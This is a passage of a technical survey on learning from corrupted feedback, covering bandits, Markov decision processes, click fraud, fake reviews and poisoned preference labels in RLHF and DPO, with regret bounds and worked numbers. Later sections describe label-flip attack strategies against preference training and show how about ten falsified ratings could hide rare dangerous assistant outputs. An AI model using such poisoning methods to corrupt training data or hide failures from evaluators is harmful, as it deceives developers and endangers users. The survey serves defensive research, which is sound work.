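These gap-dependent bounds apply only if Δ_min, the smallest gap between the best and second-best ad over all possible contexts, is positive. The version based on the reduction also assumes that the context distribution has convex support. If different ads were best for different visitors, two ads would tie for best in some contexts in between, and Δ_min would be 0. That bound therefore helps only if the same ad is best for everybody. The FTRL version allows contexts in separate clusters, each with its own best ad. However, with ten ads, five features, a gap of 0.1 and the most favorable λ, its bound for random losses drops below its adversarial bound only after about 450 million visitors, ignoring constants.

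Rewards need not be linear. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, assume only that the true reward function belongs to a known class F. Their algorithm fits a function to the data of the previous epoch by ordinary regression, then chooses probabilities that favor ads with high predicted rewards but still collect informative data on the others. If an adversary corrupts the observed rewards in at most C rounds, the regret is of order

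√(TD(C + log(|F|/δ)))

up to logarithms, where δ is the failure probability and D is K in the basic case. C multiplies T under the root. Take ten ads, a million visitors and log(|F|/δ) = 20. The bound is about 14,000 for C = 0 and about 35,000 for C = 100, so each corrupted reward adds around 200 to it. An additive bound would grow by about 1 per corrupted reward.

The extra regret comes from the regression. C false rewards among T can leave the fitted function with an average squared error of about C/T, which allows an error of √(C/T) on a typical visitor and a total of √(CT) over T visitors. Contexts alone don't make a √(CT) term unavoidable, since CW-OFUL uses weighted regression to achieve an additive dC term in the linear case, even against a strong adversary.

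### Markov decision processes

In all these models an action affects only the current round, but in an episodic Markov decision process it also affects later states. For example, a visitor moves through H pages of a site, and each page shown influences where the visitor goes next. There are S possible states and A actions, and transition probabilities determine the next state. The learner plays T episodes and competes with the best fixed policy, which assigns an action to every state.

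An adversary can corrupt the losses or the transitions, and the two differ greatly. If only the losses change, every policy still reaches each state with the same probability in every episode. The learner can estimate these probabilities and use importance weighting as before. Dann and colleagues compare their own bounds for this case with those of Jin, Huang and Luo from 2021:

| Algorithm | Adversarial losses | Random losses |
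|---|---|---|
| Jin, Huang and Luo | √(H²S²AT) · log T | H⁶S²A log²T/Δ′ |
| Reduction | √(HS²AL*) · log²T | H²S²A log³T/Δ |

Both also have the favorable √C dependence on corruption. The gaps in the last column are different quantities. Δ′ is the loss from one wrong action in some state, and Δ is the difference in value between the two best policies, which also reflects how often episodes reach that state. With H = 5 and a million episodes, the older bound is about half the newer one if the state occurs in 1% of episodes, because Δ is then about Δ′/100. If every episode passes through the state, Δ and Δ′ are similar and the newer bound is about 45 times smaller.

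Corrupted transitions do more damage, because one corrupted transition can change the losses of all the remaining steps. Suppose a lock has H steps with two buttons at each step, and only one sequence of buttons earns a reward. At each step the learner sees one of two screens, depending on whether it has made a mistake. With fixed transitions, it can work out which button leads to which screen, one step at a time. But if the adversary randomly swaps the two screens at every step except the last in every episode, the screens become useless. The learner then has to guess the whole sequence, out of about a million possibilities when H = 20. The policy that always presses the right buttons still succeeds every time, so a learner can't guarantee regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A in this situation.

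When transitions can change, the realistic goal is regret that grows slowly with a corruption budget. *Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2021) allows corruption of both rewards and transitions. Lee and colleagues point out that its bound for Markov decision processes with linear structure is far from optimal in the special case of linear bandits, where it is at least of order C²√T for C units of corruption.

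*A Model Selection Approach to Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2022) reduced the dependence to an additive C. For finitely many states and actions, its regret bound is of order √T + C, ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem, and the learner doesn't need to know C. When the transitions are fixed and only the losses are corrupted, algorithms built for that case have a stronger guarantee, with corrupted regret that grows only like √C.

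## Learning from partly poisoned clicks, reviews and preference labels

To apply these regret bounds, a site's operators have to decide who the adversary is, what the adversary sees and which kind of regret matters. The answers differ even between click fraud and fake reviews, the two cases Lykouris and colleagues started from.

In click fraud, a competitor's bots act as a weak adversary. Advertisers pay for genuine customers, so clean regret is the right measure. Corrupted regret describes revenue better only for a site that charges for bot clicks and never refunds them.

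The adversary behind fake reviews is a restaurant owner or a rival, who can read the published ratings before writing. If the site accepts reviews from anyone, every fake review reaches its target, much as with a strong adversary. If it accepts them only from people who went where the site sent them, a fake diner has to take whatever restaurant the site draws, and the adversary is weak again. This restriction reduces the unavoidable corruption term from order KC to order C. With ten restaurants and 300 fake reviews, the term falls from the order of 3,000 to the order of 300. Clean regret is again the right measure.

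### What a poisoned fraction costs

If a share ε of visits comes from bots, then C is at most εT, and a clean-regret bound of order C allows an average loss of order ε per visit. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, where clean regret of C/2 is unavoidable.

The worst case is easy to produce once ε reaches the gap. As with contamination at a fixed rate, bots that click on ad B but never on ad A can hide any gap of up to ε/(1 − ε) by making the two ads look identical throughout. At the largest gap the bots can hide, a learner that shows each ad half the time loses about εT/2 genuine clicks.

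| One million visits | ε = 0.1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption budget C | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Largest gap that bots can hide throughout | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| Clicks lost at that gap, two ads | 500 | 25,000 |
| Clean-regret rate of Tsallis-INF, ten ads, gaps of 0.1 | 4,358 | useless (above 100,000) |

Poisoning of 0.1% does little harm when a site shows two ads 500,000 times each. If both click rates are near 1/2, the standard error of the difference is about 0.001. The bots can hide a gap of about the same size, so they add little to the uncertainty from chance. With 100 million visits, the standard error falls to 0.0001, but the bots can still hide a gap of 0.001.

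The harm from 5% corruption depends on the gap between the options. If two ads have click rates of 2% and 1.5%, bots need to make up only 0.5% of visits to make them look equal. A million visits to the better ad bring only 20,000 clicks, so a bound that allows a loss of 0.05 clicks per visit, or 50,000 in total, guarantees nothing.

The site's own statistics won't show the problem, because the recorded clicks include the bots' clicks. At ε = 5%, the corrupted regret of Tsallis-INF, which is measured on those recorded clicks, is still of order 3,162, or 0.003 per visit.

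### Comparisons instead of scores

People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to give each a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models collect such choices, fit a reward model that predicts them, and train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. An attacker can poison this process simply by swapping the winner and the loser in some comparisons.

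The basic online version is the dueling bandit, where the learner sees only which of its two chosen options wins but incurs regret for both. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, reduce this to ordinary bandits and get pseudo-regret of order √(KT) for adversarial preferences and K log T/Δ_min for random ones. Flipped outcomes add a term of order C. The corresponding term in an earlier algorithm's bound was K²C/Δ_min, so with ten options and a gap of 0.1, each flip added 1,000 to the bound.

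*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) extends the guarantee to learners that show more than two options at once and receive only the winner as feedback, as in ranking and recommendation.

These dueling bounds assume that the adversary acts before the learner picks its pair, but a dishonest annotator sees both answers before labeling them. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) therefore lets the adversary see the pair and the honest label before deciding whether to flip the label, up to C times. Each option has d known features and a reward r that is linear in them. Option a beats option b with probability σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) is usually the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

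Their algorithm, RCDB, needs an upper limit on C. It reuses the idea of CW-OFUL and gives less weight to a comparison when the two options differ in a direction it has hardly explored. The regret is of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ

up to logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for general σ.

The slope matters because flipped labels distort the estimate most in lopsided comparisons. If an answer wins 98 times out of 100, the sigmoid implies a reward difference of 3.9. Flipping two of those wins to losses lowers the estimate by 0.7, while two flips in an evenly matched comparison change it by only 0.08. If rewards lie between −B and B, 1/κ is about 10 for B = 1, 57 for B = 2 and 405 for B = 3.

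A refined version of RCDB for the sigmoid removes 1/κ from the √T term, but not from the corruption term, because the adversary can concentrate its flips on lopsided comparisons. The refinement also adds a fixed term of order d²B²/κ². With d = 5, B = 2 and a million rounds, the bounds without corruption are about 283,000 for RCDB and 346,000 for the refined version, ignoring constants and logarithms. The refinement therefore improves the bound only when there are more rounds than this.

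Di and colleagues tested RCDB on simulated preferences with five features and 32 options. Each run had 2,000 rounds and 45 flips, and they averaged ten runs per setting. They tried four attacks:

- flip the first 45 labels;
- flip labels at random;
- flip only labels that agree with the true preference, leaving natural mistakes alone;
- make one inferior option win all its comparisons until the flips run out.

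RCDB had lower regret than three standard dueling algorithms under every attack. The third attack was especially damaging because the learner received only wrong labels at the start. In a separate test with 20 to 200 flipped labels, regret grew roughly in proportion to C, as the theory predicts.

### More raters do not remove a shared bias

Labels can also be wrong without an attacker, for instance because the instructions led annotators to favor long answers. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M raters who all judge each of T comparisons. A rater's probability of preferring one option may differ from the ideal probability, but the differences add up to at most ω over all T comparisons. Their algorithm has regret of order

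√(T/M) + ω

and no algorithm can improve on either term, up to logarithms.

With 10,000 comparisons and ω = 50, going from one rater to 25 lowers the rate from 150 to 70. A hundred raters lower it to 60, and no number of raters can bring it below 50. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can raise the rate to ω√T, which is 5,000 here. The assumption that ω is small also matters, because a shared bias of five percentage points in every comparison gives ω = 500, and ω then grows with T.

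### Datasets that the learner cannot extend

Much preference training uses a fixed dataset, so the learner can't request another comparison when one looks suspicious. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker can inspect such a dataset and change a share ε of the comparisons, including the options themselves. The method first fits a reward function by alternating between selecting the share 1 − ε of comparisons that the current function explains best and refitting to them. If the data cover some directions poorly, it then picks a policy that does well even under the least favorable reward function that remains plausible.

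The remaining loss depends on how well the data cover the relevant behavior. The table leaves out constants and problem size, and assumes plenty of data.

| What the comparisons cover | Order of the loss | ε = 0.1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction of the feature space | ε · exp(√ln(1/ε)) | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| The average features of a good policy | √ε | 0.032 | 0.22 |
| The directions in which a good policy varies | ε^(1/4) | 0.18 | 0.47 |

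The first rate is close to ε only when ε is tiny, and when ε is 5% it is no better than √ε. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world and left the effect on language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to several interacting agents.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains a language model to make the preferred answers more likely. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyze DPO when up to C of N preference labels are flipped, mainly for models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. In such a model, flipping a label changes the pair's gradient (its push on the model) by a vector that stays the same throughout training. The vector's length s_i depends on how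 much the two answers differ, not on which was labeled as preferred, so a defender can compute it in advance without knowing which labels are false.

Their method Trim-K removes the C pairs with the largest s_i, and a softer version only gives them less weight. If s is the largest value among the remaining pairs, the explicit bound on the error in the average gradient is

(C·s + sum of the C largest s_i)/N + C·s/(N − C)

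The first part is the error from discarding honest data, and the second comes from flips among the pairs that remain. This bound alone does not show that trimming helps, because in ordinary DPO, C flips change the average gradient by at most (sum of the C largest s_i)/N, which is already smaller. Trimming helps when the discarded pairs push the model in about the same direction as the rest, so that losing them does little harm. In experiments on three public preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found trimming most useful when the attacker concentrated on high-impact pairs.

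*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats flipped preference labels as noise whose probability depends on the pair being compared, estimates that probability and corrects the DPO loss for it. This method is better suited to honest mistakes by annotators than to an attacker who changes tactics.

### When the best option changes or does not exist

Regret compares the learner with one fixed option. Suppose ad A has a click probability of 0.6 and ad B 0.5 for half a million visitors, and the probabilities then swap for the next half million. Either ad alone averages 0.55, so a learner with zero regret may collect 50,000 fewer clicks than one that switched at the right time. The √(KT) bound still holds, but a fixed ad is a poor benchmark here. Treating the swap as corruption doesn't help either, because the total corruption C would be 50,000. A contextual bandit solves the problem only if the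 context predicts the change.

Comparisons can also be cyclic, as when a group of people prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No option then beats all the others, and no single reward function can explain the labels. A learner can still look for the option with the highest Borda score, which is its average chance of beating another option, but this takes more data. For ten options and a million rounds, the adversarial rate of Akash and colleagues, ignoring constants, is 3,162 when one option beats all others and about 68,600 for the Borda score.

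### When exploration stops

Algorithms such as BARBAR and Tsallis-INF recover from an attack because they keep trying options that look bad. This stops when an operator deletes an ad after a bad week, or when a developer trains a model once and releases it. The regret bounds then no longer rule out a permanent mistake caused by the attack. The bounds of Mandal and colleagues still apply to a fixed dataset, but only if it covers the good options well enough.

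A little exploration may not be enough to recover from poisoned feedback. Rangi, Xu and colleagues prove in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that, for large enough T, UCB plays every arm at least ln(T/2) times in T rounds, whatever the rewards. With ten arms and a million rounds, that guarantees only 13 plays of each arm, far too few to outweigh a hundred false zeros.

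### When rewards have no ceiling

Clicks are 0 or 1, but revenue per visitor can be much larger. Suppose one visitor in ten buys product A for $1 and one in a thousand buys product B for $1,000. A earns $0.10 per visitor on average, and B earns $1. If the site caps rewards at $1 to meet the theorems' assumptions, B's average falls to $0.001, and the guarantee is then for finding A, even though B earns more.

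Dividing all rewards by 1,000 keeps the options in the right order but makes every bound 1,000 times larger in dollars. Over a million visitors, the √(KT) rate becomes $1.4 million, more than the $900,000 lost by always showing A. Each falsified sale can also count for $1,000. Methods based on medians tolerate a few huge errors, but they need assumptions about the genuine rewards, and a median would ignore B's rare sales.

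Preference labels can't exceed 1, but the rewards behind them also need a limit. RCDB's bound grows exponentially with B.

### When an average hides the harm

Suppose a new version of an assistant improves the average rating by 0.01 but gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000. If ratings lie between 0 and 1 and a dangerous conversation scores 0, then over a million conversations these failures lower the total rating by at most 10 points, while the better ratings raise it by 10,000. A learner with zero regret therefore chooses the new version. An attacker needs to falsify only about ten ratings to hide the failures.

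One remedy is to judge a policy by its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of its outcomes. If a conversation scores 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and p is at most α, the CVaR is 1 − p/α. With p = 1/100,000 and α = 1/10,000, the failures lower the CVaR by 0.1 but the ordinary average by only 0.00001.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, combine this measure with RCDB's weighting. Up to logarithms, their main regret terms over T episodes with known transition probabilities are

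(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα)

Because CVaR is sensitive to rare failures, it is also vulnerable to false labels. At α = 1/10,000, the corruption term is 10,000 times larger than for an ordinary average.

Ni and Lai tested a much milder case, with α = 0.2, 6,000 episodes and 20 flips. Across four attacks, their method had average regret between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that protects against corruption but doesn't weight the comparisons. A third version, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the protected ones, but its confidence sets were wrong in all ten runs under one attack with 80 flips, so its low regret came without a valid guarantee.

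Corruption can also affect the recorded costs rather than the rewards. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expensive ad that is repeatedly recorded as cheap. The learner then favors the ad, while its accounts still appear to be within budget. The paper's algorithm keeps recorded spending within the budget, and true spending exceeds the budget by at most the total amount by which the cost records were falsified.

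### When feedback describes someone else's choices

Bandit theory assumes that the learner sees a result every time it acts, but most diners never write a review, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose 1% of happy diners and 4% of unhappy ones post a review. If a restaurant pleases 90% of its guests, 69% of its reviews will be positive. A rival that pleases only 80% but persuades 3% of its happy guests to post will have 75% positive reviews. The worse restaurant looks better even though every review is genuine, and collecting more reviews won't correct the ranking.

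If the bias from diners choosing whether to post reviews is treated as corruption, the total corruption C grows in proportion to the number of diners T, so the regret bounds allow a constant loss per diner. Importance weighting could correct the bias if the site knew each diner's probability of posting, but it usually doesn't. The site can instead survey a random sample of the diners it sent to restaurants and follow up until nearly all of them answer. Data from another site's recommendations have the same problem and must also meet the coverage conditions for fixed datasets.

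### Paying to check some of the feedback

A follow-up survey is one form of verified feedback, where the learner pays to see a reward that no attacker can corrupt. The simplest method from Rangi and colleagues verifies every observation until it has identified the best arm with error probability 1/T, then plays that arm for the remaining rounds and ignores all further feedback. Its expected regret is of order Σ log T/Δ_i however much the attacker corrupts. It needs order Σ log T/Δ_i² verifications, and no algorithm can restore logarithmic regret if its number of verifications grows more slowly than log T.

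Whether this is practical depends on the gaps. Under the elimination rule from the earlier examples, two ads with a gap of 0.2 need about 5,500 verified displays out of a million, while ten ads with gaps of 0.1 need about 110,000, or 11% of the traffic. The learner ignores feedback after it chooses an ad, so the method relies on the best ad staying the same.

If the site can make only B verifications and the attacker can corrupt without limit, regret of order T√(K/B) is unavoidable in the worst case. The sum of regret and verifications is therefore at least of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million visitors.

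Rangi and colleagues modify BARBAR to handle a weak attacker with a limited budget. The learner uses B verifications to check the first B/K plays of each of the K arms, and later keeps every epoch's average from moving too far from the verified one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, corruption then adds at most K times the smaller of C and T/√(B/K) to the regret. For two ads, a million visitors, 20,000 verifications and C = 50,000, this bound is 20,000 clicks, compared with 100,000 without verification. However, with failure probabilities of 1%, the omitted logarithms multiply the 20,000 by about 55, so verification doesn't improve the proven bound at this scale.

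Random checks are a poor way to find rare failures. If only one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a developer would have to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Checking conversations that users or automated filters have flagged takes far less work, but it misses the failures that neither flagged.
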